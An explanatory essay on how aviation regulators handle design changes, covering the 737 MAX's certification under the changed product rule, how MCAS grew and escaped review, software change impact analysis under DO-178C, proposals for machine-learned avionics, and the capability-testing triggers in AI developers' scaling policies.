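Together, the two steps exceed the 10 per cent limit in the FAA's later tables for transport aeroplanes, though neither does alone. The FAA had no such limit in the 1960s, so nobody was evading it. The result also depends on the measure used. The engines' maximum continuous thrust rose from 12,600 to 13,700 pounds, an increase of only 8.7 per cent. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the same modest development exceeds the limit.

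Boeing's baseline product for the MAX 8 was the 737-800, approved in March 1998. The MAX 8 was therefore formally compared with a 19-year-old design, although parts of the aeroplane dated from 1967. These older parts included both structure and the basic arrangement of the electronics, which had remained largely unchanged according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Functions such as the autopilot and the autothrottle each have their own computer system, with only loose connections between them. This arrangement still constrained design decisions 50 years later.

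The FAA had set up this review in 2019 with 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, under an independent chairman. None of the FAA members had worked on the MAX certification.

### Twelve significant changes

The special committee lists 12 changes to the MAX 8 that Boeing identified as significant when it applied for certification. Six directly concern the new engines: the engines, their mountings and casings, a longer nose landing gear to keep them clear of the ground, and strengthening of the main landing gear, the wing, and the tail and fuselage. The others are new winglets, a reshaped tail cone, a digital system for taking air from the engines, electronically controlled spoilers, a modified fuel system and "system revisions". The system revisions included MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both accidents.

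The FAA knew that the MAX differed significantly from its predecessor but decided that the changes were not extensive enough to need a new type certificate. FAA staff told the Joint Authorities Technical Review that they had no doubt about this, and the review team agreed that the decision complied with the regulations and guidance of the time.

Boeing treated the cockpit displays separately from the main group of changes, whose stated purpose was to reduce fuel consumption and noise around airports. It replaced six display units with four new ones, each 9 by 12 inches, and redesigned the main instrument panel. It considered five systems, including the cockpit voice recorder and the collision avoidance system, to be affected by the new displays but not by the main group, and it showed their compliance as part of the display change. The FAA and Boeing agreed that the changed product rule did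 not require any significant change in the design of the flight deck.

The rule's grouping step allows for this, but the crew has to use everything in the cockpit at once, whichever group each item came from. The grouping made it easier to keep older cockpit rules for an aeroplane with twelve significant changes.

### Rules of several dates

The MAX 8's certification basis began with that of the 737-800. For the changed parts and the areas they affected, Boeing and the FAA added part 25 as it stood at Amendment 25-137, the latest version on the date of application. They then negotiated exceptions between 2012 and 2015. Boeing also accepted some later rules on gust and manoeuvre loads so that its different models could share parts.

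The special committee dates the application to January 2012, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review dates it to 30 June of that year. Neither review explains the difference, but the FAA's five-year limit on applications may be the reason, because approval in March 2017 came slightly more than five years after the January date.

About 40 regulations had documented exceptions. Four rules that bear on the crew and the flight controls illustrate how complicated the result was:

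| Rule | Subject | Status on the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1322 | Alerts to the crew | Parts of Amendment 25-131, with some separately agreed conditions |
| 25.1302 | Equipment that the crew uses | Listed for the whole aircraft but applied only in part |
| 25.1309 | Equipment and systems, including their failures | Latest amendment, but with old guidance on how to comply |
| 25.1329 | Autopilot and flight guidance | Amendment 25-119 for the whole aircraft, with no exceptions |

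For crew alerting, the MAX met five provisions of section 25.1322 at Amendment 25-131. Two others were covered by "additional design requirements and conditions", a category that the FAA's directives and guidance did not define. One of those conditions was technically equivalent to part of Amendment 25-38, the version in the certification basis of the Next Generation 737s. The data sheet did not make this clear, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review needed considerable background knowledge to work it out.

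Boeing justified the exceptions by arguing that airlines would replace their Next Generation 737s with the MAX and that experienced 737 pilots would fly both, so a different alerting system might confuse them. This is a serious argument for an airline with a mixed fleet, because a pilot who moves between two similar cockpits may react wrongly if the same fault produces different warnings. But Boeing's assumption about the pilots was wrong. Some airlines, among them Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots went straight to it, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

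If similarity to the previous model justifies an old alerting system on this model, it will also justify the same system on every later one. The case for the exception would grow stronger as more pilots became used to the old design, even as the standard moved further from it.

Section 25.1302 requires an applicant to show that trained crew members can safely use the installed equipment, individually and in combination. For the MAX, Boeing and the FAA applied the rule only to some areas, although the data sheet listed no exception. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply, and nobody designed a human factors test for it. The review team noted that the rule could not apply to the whole aircraft anyway, because it depends on the alerting rule, which the MAX met only in part.

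Section 25.1309, which covers failures of systems, was at the latest amendment, so this part of the certification basis was nominally up to date. An advisory group had recommended changes to the rule and its guidance in 2001, but the FAA had not adopted them, and Boeing could still use what the team called "geriatric guidance". The changed product rule is based on comparing versions of a regulation, so it cannot correct a regulation that the authority has left out of date.

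The data sheet records full compliance with section 25.1329 for the MAX's autopilot. But the autopilot did not disconnect automatically when the pilots got a stall warning from the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. The team could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance and asked the FAA to check, but it did not conclude that the aircraft failed to comply.

### How MCAS grew

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a software function in the MAX's flight control computer. It pitches the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed it to act only in manual flight, with the flaps up and an abnormally high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Pilots ordinarily adjust the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that they do not have to hold a constant force on the control column.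 MCAS instead moved it to make the column harder to pull back.

Boeing introduced MCAS for tightening turns at high speed, in which the MAX otherwise risked failing part 25's requirements for handling in manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the military tanker derived from the 767 already used a version of it.

During the flight test programme, Boeing found the MAX's behaviour near a stall unacceptable with only the older speed trim system, another function that moves the stabiliser automatically. It therefore extended MCAS to low speeds. The software used a table of values to decide how to act, and Boeing added low-speed values to this table. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the change through successive revisions of the software's requirements:

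| Revision | Content | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only, as on the tanker | Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures, and the last update of the system safety assessment |
| D | Low-speed values added during flight tests | No documented analysis |
| E | Version on the certified MAX 8 | No documented analysis |

Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical condition and that extending MCAS to low speeds needed no new safety assessment. This would have been reasonable if the two versions had differed only in how often they activated. But the review's chairman said MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign" system to "a much more aggressive" one, and the change also extended it to a part of flight for which Boeing had not originally designed it.

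#### The assumptions behind the hazard ratings

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure, with a required probability of no more than one in a thousand. A "hazardous" rating applied to another MCAS failure condition, and this required a probability of one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by the probability of one in a thousand that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. The failure itself could then have a probability as high as one in ten thousand:

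0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The team considered this a non-standard use of the one-in-a-thousand figure. In its view, the FAA's guidance provided the figure for choosing which handling cases to test in flight, not for showing that a system was reliable enough.

According to the special committee, Boeing rated the hazard of a wrong MCAS activation as lower than that of a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which pilots already trained. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem in one second and respond three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

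The arithmetic is right, but the evidence for the four seconds is poor. The figure came from instructions to test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the three-second part dates to at least 1968. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. The review cited FAA research in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of active airline pilots also found much longer reaction times than the guidance assumed, even when the pilots expected the event.

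Boeing also assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each wrong activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. According to the FAA's (2020) summary of its review of the MAX, if a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack, MCAS reset whenever the pilot used and released the electric trim switch, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so repeated commands could put it so far out of trim that the crew could no longer compensate with the elevator, the hinged surface behind the stabiliser.

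The sensor failure could also set off several cockpit warnings at once and distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing had analysed a combined failure in which the aircraft lost one angle-of-attack signal and received a false one from the other side. It already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing did not separately analyse a single false signal, which looked less serious, although one such signal was now enough to activate MCAS.

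This is a subtler problem than an unexamined change. The worst case was still the same, so the analysis still seemed to cover everything, but a much more likely failure had become far more dangerous. A reviewer who checks only whether the maximum severity has risen will miss this kind of change.

#### Who knew about it

The FAA knew about MCAS, and its pilots flew tests with the function on and off, but the agency lacked a complete description of it. Boeing did not update the certification plans, or some of the documents it had to submit, to show that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. Many of those documents were revisions of documents for the Next Generation models, so the description of MCAS was split among several of them, and different groups in the FAA received different pieces. The review team thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, the agency would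 probably have required a special analysis, which would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for flight crews. As a result, pilots knew less about the function, and the FAA board that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of it and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Under FAA guidance, Boeing could also put most operating procedures in this manual, which the agency did not approve, and later change them without its approval.

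FAA oversight became less direct as the project went on. The FAA initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35 to Boeing's authorised unit. It later delegated more of them, including system safety documents related to MCAS. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for five aircraft programmes, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The team thought that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not object to delegation in itself.

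### What the technical review recommended

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or human factors. The team based this on two weeks with Boeing's certification documents and on briefings from Boeing and the FAA. Export controls and the rules on accident investigations limited what the team could see, and its remit covered only the flight control system.

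Its most useful finding is that the rule has engineers trace effects in one direction, from a change to the areas it affects. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not alter how they worked, so they were not an affected area. But MCAS acted on their signal, which meant the sensors could now cause the stabiliser to move. Tracing effects only from the change outward did not require anyone to assess the sensors again.

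The team therefore recommended that the assessment also cover "areas affecting a change." For MCAS, that would have meant tracing the function's inputs as well as its outputs and asking whether each input was reliable enough for its new use. This modest amendment keeps the rest of the procedure intact. It seems to address the failure better than a lower numerical threshold would, since no limit on weight or thrust would have drawn attention to a sensor.

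The existing rule could also have caught the problem through its test of whether certification assumptions still hold. The team found that MCAS, at least under certain conditions, invalidated earlier assumptions about how a crew would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, and that Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier programmes without formally validating them. The test works only if people know what the assumptions are and check them, but Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separately from the design requirements, with no obvious procedure for checking them again as the design developed.

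The first of the team's 12 main recommendations was to revise the rule together with other authorities. It contains several demands, and some are much heavier than others:

- Applicants should evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including the flight crew and maintenance crew.
- They should assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they show otherwise.
- Authorities should have criteria for deciding when the core features of an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in the latest rules, so that the manufacturer must alter the design or apply for a new certificate.
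- The guidance on substantial changes should cover software and changes in the roles of the crews, because it concentrated on large structural changes.

The second demand would shift more of the burden of proof to the applicant. As Boeing applied the rule, engineers presented each change and its affected areas separately, showing compliance one regulation at a time. The team said that section 21.101 was always meant to start from the whole aircraft instead. If that is correct, part of the remedy is to enforce the rule as originally intended.

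Assessing the whole aircraft for every change could become unmanageable. The team partly addressed this by proposing that the depth of the assessment be proportional to the change's effect on the aircraft. But somebody must estimate that effect before doing the detailed work, and Boeing's early estimate for MCAS was wrong. Its engineers thought that MCAS was an established function and that extending it to low speeds was not critical. A proportionate system would have allowed the same mistake unless it had a way to revise the first estimate when the design changed.

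Setting criteria for core features is even harder. The team observed that none existed and did not supply any, so it remains unclear how an authority would tell a design that has reached its limit from one that only needs another exception. The team's recommendations were also those of its members, as the FAA had not asked for a consensus.

### Would a new certificate have made the MAX safer?

The special committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether the aircraft would have received closer scrutiny if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate, and whether the result would have been safer. According to the committee, every expert answered no to both questions.

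The committee largely accepted this view. It found that the FAA evaluated new and amended certificates by the same structured process, and that the important issue was whether the aircraft was as safe as practicable. It added that amended certificates improve safety by letting manufacturers replace old aeroplanes with better versions of proven designs.

One good argument for this position does not depend on the interviews. MCAS was among the changes that the FAA had to examine under the current rules. A new certificate would not have lengthened the four-second pilot response time that Boeing assumed, improved the old guidance on system failures, or made Boeing update its safety assessment after Revision C. The FAA would also have had to examine every unchanged part of the aeroplane with the same limited staff, which might have left less time for the flight controls.

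The interviews are weaker evidence than their unanimity suggests. The committee's sources included Boeing, Airbus, Gulfstream, the FAA and several trade associations, many of which benefit from amended certificates or administer them. Pilots' unions and members of the technical review also gave presentations, so the sources were not only from industry. But the committee did not publish the individual answers, and its instructions excluded a technical evaluation of the aircraft that could have tested them.

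The committee also misstates the rule in its report. It writes that a change which meets any of the three tests for a significant change is automatically substantial and needs a new certificate, but soon afterwards it describes the tests correctly. If the first version were right, the MAX's 12 significant changes would have required a new certificate. The error does not invalidate the committee's conclusions, but it makes the report less authoritative on the line between significant and substantial changes.

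The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives specific reasons to doubt that scrutiny would have been the same under a new certificate. Boeing could not have claimed the changed product rule's exceptions. It would have had to meet the alerting rule in full or obtain an exemption, and to apply section 25.1302 to the whole cockpit. The assessment would have covered the angle-of-attack sensors even though they were old. Boeing would also have had less reason to describe MCAS by revising older documents, a practice the review team blamed for the fragmented account the FAA received.

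This evidence contradicts the claim that the type of certificate made no difference to what engineers had to examine, though it doesn't prove that they would have noticed the danger. The technical review is also the stronger source on the narrower question of how the FAA oversaw MCAS. The special committee found that the agency had chosen its level of involvement appropriately, while the technical review compared the documents the agency received with the design Boeing certified, and found gaps.

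Later events partly support both reviews. After the accidents, the FAA kept all MCAS-related approvals for itself. The agency reports that more than 40 of its staff worked full time on the aircraft and that it spent over 60,000 hours on the review. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and stops while the pilot still has enough elevator control. An integrated safety analysis also identified a different, extremely remote failure in the flight control computers that required a timely response from the pilots, and Boeing added a monitor to detect it.

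The FAA did all this without requiring a new type certificate, which supports the special committee's belief that the certificate does not itself make an aircraft safe. But engineers found the additional failure because they examined the function as a whole, as the technical review had recommended. The case is limited evidence for either position, because the engineers already knew from two accidents which part of the aeroplane to examine most closely.

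The two reviews disagreed about certificates but recommended similar reforms. The special committee also found that nobody had required or presented an assessment of the total operational risk. It wanted the FAA to consider how several changes over time affect the crew's ability to manage the aircraft, and it asked for guidance on the danger of carrying old assumptions into repeatedly adapted systems. The main difference is that the technical review proposed a point beyond which an old design could not continue, and the special committee did not.

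Such a limit would address the changes accumulated from 1967 to 2017, but much of the trouble with MCAS arose within a single project. The changed product rule compares a proposed aircraft with earlier approved versions, not Revision D of a function with Revision C while certification is under way. A new type certificate would not have added that comparison either. An applicant needs a separate trigger that reopens the safety assessment whenever the design no longer matches the version that engineers assessed.

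## Changes to aircraft software and to machine-learned functions

Aircraft software has its own procedure for design changes, set out in a standard that RTCA, an American standards body, wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard is called DO-178C by RTCA and ED-12C by EUROCAE. The FAA and EASA both accept the standard as a way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. An engineer who wants to change one number in approved software must compare the proposed version with a recorded one, work out what else the number affects, and repeat the relevant tests.

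The procedure depends on tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement. Engineers cannot do this in the same way for a machine-learned function, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

### Assurance levels and configuration records

Safety engineers assign software a level according to the worst failure it could cause or contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. "Major" and "minor" here describe failures, not changes, so a change to Level A software can be minor.

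The level determines how much evidence the applicant needs. According to Rapita Systems, a supplier of software testing tools, DO-178C contains 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification, and fewer apply at lower levels. At the higher levels the applicant must also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised.

Engineers measure a software change against a baseline set by two records. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) define a software configuration index, which identifies the exact configuration of the software product, and a similar index for the environment in which the developer built and tested it, which helps others reproduce that environment later. The FAA also requires an inspection before certification flight tests to confirm that the aircraft carries the approved version.

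These records are more precise than the data sheets for whole aircraft.

### Change impact analysis step by step

Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the agency still lists as active, an applicant who changes software must determine the extent of the change, its impact, and the verification needed to ensure that the software still does its job and meets the rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) contains the same duty in nearly the same words, because the two agencies harmonised their texts.

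The FAA gave more detail in an order to its own staff, FAA (2003), which it cancelled in 2018. It moved some of the material to newer documents and dropped the rest, so the old order is history, but it remains a clear description of the work:

1. Engineers identify the software requirements, design, code and tests that the change touches, and any new functions it adds.
2. They follow the flow of data and control between components to find parts that nobody edited but that will behave differently.
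3. They check that enough memory, processing time and capacity on the connections between systems remains.
4. They look for changes in the development environment, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) or different compiler settings.
5. They assess the effects on the aircraft's operation, including altered gains, filters, limits, warnings and pilot workload.
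6. They list the tests and analyses to repeat, and write any new tests needed.

The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) give a similar but shorter list. In both versions, the analysis covers unchanged components that the change affects, as it does for aircraft under the changed product rule. The 2003 order also flagged changes to a component that supplies input to a safety-related function. That criterion applies only when the component itself has changed, so it would not by itself have brought the unaltered angle-of-attack sensors that fed MCAS into the analysis.

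### When a software change is major

The general test of an "appreciable effect" on airworthiness also applies to software, but EASA's guidance on classification adds specific criteria. If a failure could have a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect, EASA treats a software change as major in any of three situations:

- The change alters the executable code of Level A or B software, unless it only moves a parameter within a range that the applicant had already verified for the previously certified version.
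- The software moves up or down from Level A, B or C.
- Engineers change Level C executable code "deeply", for example by re-engineering it for a new processor.

The exception for parameters is hard to apply because EASA's general conditions make a change major if it affects a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. Level A and B software usually performs such functions, so under a strict reading almost no changes would qualify for the exception. EASA presumably intends a small, already verified adjustment to count as having no appreciable effect, but an applicant in doubt should ask the agency.

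The FAA's 2003 order gave similar examples of minor changes: a gain that stays within the band originally tested and approved, a different format for maintenance information, or an added output interface. The agency ruled out classifying changes by the number of lines changed. This is sensible, since that number is a poor guide to a change's effect and a single line can disable a warning, but it leaves software with no equivalent of the 10 per cent limit on an airliner's weight.

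Some small changes are major because they could give intruders access to aircraft systems. EASA's example is a new digital connection between the aircraft control network and the network for the airline's information systems, which is major if the applicant needs to mitigate a resulting unsafe condition. AIA (2022), the trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, found that the guidance on analysing the security effects of changes did not match the established processes for systems, software and hardware. It preferred a method in which engineers identify the direct changes and the affected areas, then classify the change by relative risk, from minor to substantial.

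Under the 2003 order, an applicant could agree with the FAA on a procedure for classifying changes, and the FAA then reviewed the procedure periodically. The applicant documented and verified minor changes without further oversight, but still sent the FAA a description and supporting evidence.

### One changed constant, from request to tests

Suppose that pilots of a regional jet report a slight sideways sway at about 250 knots. The aircraft has a yaw damper, a function that moves the rudder to suppress such oscillations. Its software measures how fast the nose is swinging, in degrees per second, and multiplies this by a gain from a table to get the rudder angle. The software is Level B. An engineer asks to raise one entry:

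| Airspeed | Approved gain | Proposed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 knots | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 300 knots | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The engineer records a problem report, identifies the released version as the baseline, and traces the requirement on damping to the table and the code that reads it. The software interpolates in a straight line between the listed speeds, so editing one entry changes the gain, and therefore the aircraft's behaviour, everywhere between 200 and 300 knots. For example, the gain rises from 0.90 to 0.95 at 225 knots and from 0.70 to 0.75 at 275 knots.

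Data flow reveals a more serious effect. A separate monitor calculates the rudder angle from its own copy of the table, and switches the yaw damper off if the two results differ by more than 0.4 degrees. When the nose swings at 5 degrees per second at 250 knots, the old and new gains give:

0.80 × 5 = 4.0 degrees

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 degrees

The difference is 0.5 degrees, so the monitor would disconnect a healthy yaw damper. The engineer must change both copies. Nobody had proposed changing the monitor, and a review of the edited table alone would have missed the problem.

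The table stays the same size, so memory use and timing don't change. If the developer compiles the table into the program, the executable code changes. If the table is a separate data file, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item, the program can stay the same. But the applicant must handle the data under a process the authority has accepted, or establish a new one under DO-178C.

Suppose the original tests covered gains up to 0.15 above or below the table at every speed from 200 to 300 knots. The largest increase is 0.10, so the change falls within the verified range, and the applicant can argue that it is minor. An increase from 0.80 to 1.00 would fall outside the range and make the change major. The applicant then reruns these tests:

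| Test | Reason |
|---|---|
| Comparison of both tables with the approved values | To confirm that only the intended entry changed |
| Yaw damper tests from 200 to 300 knots, including the limit on rudder movement | The gain changes between the listed speeds, and a higher gain reaches the limit sooner |
| Monitor tests, with and without a deliberate fault | The monitor must accept the new gain and still detect a real error |
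| Integration tests on the aircraft's own type of computer | The new version must load and work with connected systems |
| Handling tests in a simulator or in flight | Needed only where earlier tests do not cover the new gain |

Earlier test results for functions such as the fuel display remain valid if the data flow analysis shows no link to the change. Under the FAA's 2003 order, components that were affected but unchanged needed tests of their requirements and of their connections to other components, but not necessarily a new measurement of internal coverage. That exception does not apply to the monitor in this example, because its table has also changed. Finally, the applicant updates the configuration index and summarises the impact analysis in the documents that the authority can inspect.

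### Whether software changes add up

The impact analysis compares new software with what the FAA's best practices call "the released software baseline upon which the proposed software is to be built", normally the previous release. Neither the FAA's two 2017 circulars nor EASA's matching guidance requires a further comparison with the version originally approved. The 2003 order did list how many times the software had changed since its original certification, and why, as a factor to consider for older systems. It set no limit on the number of changes, and the documents that replaced it do not include this factor.

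This omission matters less than it would for an airframe, because engineers test software against its requirements rather than against the previous version. If each analysis correctly finds everything that a change affects, the hundredth version meets its requirements as well as the first did, however much the code has changed.

The weak point is the assumption that each analysis correctly identifies the affected components. If each analysis has a 1 per cent chance of missing one, and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 changes is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Later tests may find the error, but only if someone has a reason to rerun them.

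Verified ranges have a similar problem. A year after changing the gain, engineers might adjust a filter in the yaw damper, again within its tested range. Each change could be minor although nobody had tested the new gain with the new filter setting. The FAA addressed this problem in 2003 for one special case, software that airlines may adjust themselves. It warned that testing each adjustable value throughout its own range was generally not enough, and it expected applicants to verify particular sets of values. Three constants with ten settings each have 1,000 combinations, and ten such constants have 10 billion.

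The 2003 order dealt well with accumulated changes only for computing margins. The FAA's examples of changes that could affect safety included those that left a memory margin of less than 5 per cent or a timing margin of less than 10 per cent. Because these limits are set on the remaining margin, they apply equally to a series of small changes and a single large one. If software uses 80 per cent of its memory and each release adds 1.5 percentage points, ten releases bring it to 95 per cent and the eleventh crosses the limit. The best practices that replaced the chapter contain no such figures.

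Accumulated changes do not require old software to meet the newest standard either. An applicant may keep modifying software under the edition of DO-178 used for its original approval, even the first one, from 1982. To do so, the applicant must have maintained the original plans, processes and tools, use only development techniques that the authority has evaluated, and not claim to meet DO-178C. Boeing similarly used old guidance on system failures for the MAX. After a software developer upgrades to DO-178C, however, it must make all later modifications under processes that meet that standard. The rule for aircraft cabins is less strict, because a new interior can return to an older standard.

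### What ends reliance on earlier evidence

Earlier test results support a new version only if the conditions that produced them still hold. The authorities identify several events after which the results no longer support it, mostly regardless of how many lines of code changed.

| Event | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| New compiler or compiler settings | Analyse the effect on the executable code and repeat the verification that this calls for |
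| New or changed verification tool | Analyse the effect, then reverify or requalify the tool |
| New processor or connected hardware | Assess timing, connections and compatibility again |
| The software needs a higher assurance level | Upgrade the software's whole development baseline |
| Safety problems in service, or unresolved problem reports | Plan to resolve them, and correct faults in the development process before reuse |
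| Old development environment no longer usable | Update all processes to DO-178C before modifying the software |
| Significantly different use | Assess the software again for that use |

A new compiler can change the machine code that runs on the aircraft even when the source code is identical. The earlier tests ran on the old machine code, so applying their results to the new code needs a new justification.

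The rule on new uses also affects software that nobody has edited. The FAA's 2003 order gave the example of an air data computer, which calculates height and speed from air pressure. Engineers had approved it for piston aircraft below 14,500 feet, and an applicant wanted to install it on a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet. The program was the same, but the original tests had not covered those conditions. The order did not define how different a use had to be for the rule to apply, and left that decision to the authority or its authorised representative.

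Tools can introduce errors or fail to detect them. An applicant qualifies a tool by showing that it is reliable enough to replace a check that people would otherwise make. Current FAA guidance requires an impact analysis if the qualified tool or its operating environment changes.

### Proposals for machine-learned functions

With machine learning, engineers can no longer trace a requirement to a particular line of code. For example, a camera system that finds runways may contain a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights that a training program has adjusted to fit example images. Engineers can require the system to find a runway at a given distance, but they can't normally identify the weights that make it do so.

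EASA began with discussion papers. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* covered systems that assist a person, and *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* added systems that work together with a person. These levels describe how work is divided between human and machine and are unrelated to software Levels A to E. Both papers cover models that the developer trains and freezes before approval, but not models that continue to learn in operation.

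EASA then published a formal rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems built by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers, and by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples.

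The proposal is a general framework. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. These include the rules on design changes, so the second proposal is the more natural place to give retraining its own class.

In a 2026 discussion paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA said that AI assurance includes configuration control, performance monitoring, robustness tests, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. The applicant must show that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to operate. Training data therefore becomes part of the evidence, much as source code is for ordinary software.

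The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. The agency considers learned systems easier to assure, because engineers can assess a particular version before anyone flies with it. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not amend the rules on design changes.

SAE International and EUROCAE have drafted a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). It is meant to supply the guidance on data and training that existing process standards lack. Its initial scope is also limited to models trained by supervised learning before approval, so all three efforts start from a fixed model.

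### Whether retraining is a design change

Retraining a fixed model changes its weights, which determine what the software does. Under the existing rules, retraining is a design change even if the developer edits no code, because the software on the aircraft no longer matches the approved configuration. EASA's guidance on classifying changes has no separate entry for trained models, so the ordinary classification criteria apply.

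For Level A or B software, retraining would almost certainly be a major change, because it alters the executable code or the data that controls it. The exception for a parameter within a verified range was written for a different situation. A developer might show that every weight stayed within the range it had in earlier versions, but this would prove very little, because behaviour depends on the weights in combination. The FAA's warning about combinations of adjustable values applies much more strongly to a network with a million of them.

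The classification is less clear for Level C software. Retraining from scratch replaces every weight and could reasonably count as a deep change, but a short round of further training might not. Level D software falls outside EASA's software criteria, so the applicant would have to judge whether the new model has an appreciable effect on airworthiness. Retraining alone would not normally be a significant change under the changed product rule at any level. It could become one if the developer also extended the system to conditions that invalidated the original assumptions, such as by using a daytime runway detector at night.

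Whether a change is classed as minor or major matters less than how it is tested. In the yaw damper example, engineers could show that the fuel display had no connection to the altered table, but they have no comparable way to show that new training images of snowy runways did not change the network's performance on dry ones. A cautious applicant would treat the whole model as affected and repeat every performance test, even after a small addition to the training data.

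This often takes less work than it sounds, since a computer can run a large set of stored images through a new model overnight. But a stored test set becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 retrained models each fail on 1 per cent of runway images, and the developer tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each model should fail on about ten. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically fail on only about five, and the developer will be tempted to report a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the true rate. Testing the chosen model on new images would remove this bias.

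A model that learns in service raises a more basic problem, because each aircraft in a fleet could soon have a different version. The type certificate approves a defined configuration, and the inspection before a flight test confirms that the correct version is aboard. Neither means much if the software changes itself on the next flight.

The closest existing arrangement is user-modifiable software, which an airline may change within limits agreed in advance without asking the authority again. Under the 2003 order, such changes could not affect safety margins, crew workload or the rest of the software, and a protective mechanism had to keep the modifiable software separate from the rest. A learning function that only adjusted, say, the order of items on a maintenance screen could fit those terms, but one that learned how to move the rudder could not, because every useful thing it learned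 would change the aircraft's handling.

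## Reassessment triggers in AI developers' policies and AI law

No authority issues a type certificate for a large AI model. The developer decides when a change calls for new safety tests, mostly under its own policy and, more recently, also under European and American law. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing organisation METR helped Anthropic write its policy, published in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar one that December. Like the FAA, both companies had to deal with cumulative changes, because a model can improve through one very large training run or through dozens of small updates.

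### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute usually produces a more capable model, but better training methods do too, so the raw count understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques.

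Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and then finds a method that gets the same result with half as many. A new model trained by the better method with 2 × 10²⁵ operations should perform like one trained by the old method with 4 × 10²⁵, so effective compute has quadrupled while raw compute has doubled.

Engineers estimate effective compute from test performance. They work out how test results improve with compute under a fixed method, then find the point on that curve that matches the new model. Anthropic first suggested using a model's error in predicting text from a test set. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, mentions a weighted mix of data on subjects such as coding and science, and calls the method an open research question. A threshold of "4x effective compute" is therefore a threshold on test performance,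 expressed in units of compute.

### The triggers of 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from new tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but its next test would come by 396, before it reached the dangerous level. With a buffer of only a factor of three, the danger would begin at 300, and the model could pass that level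 before its next test.

If a test gave a warning before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company had to lock down access to the weights, and senior staff had to consider deleting them.

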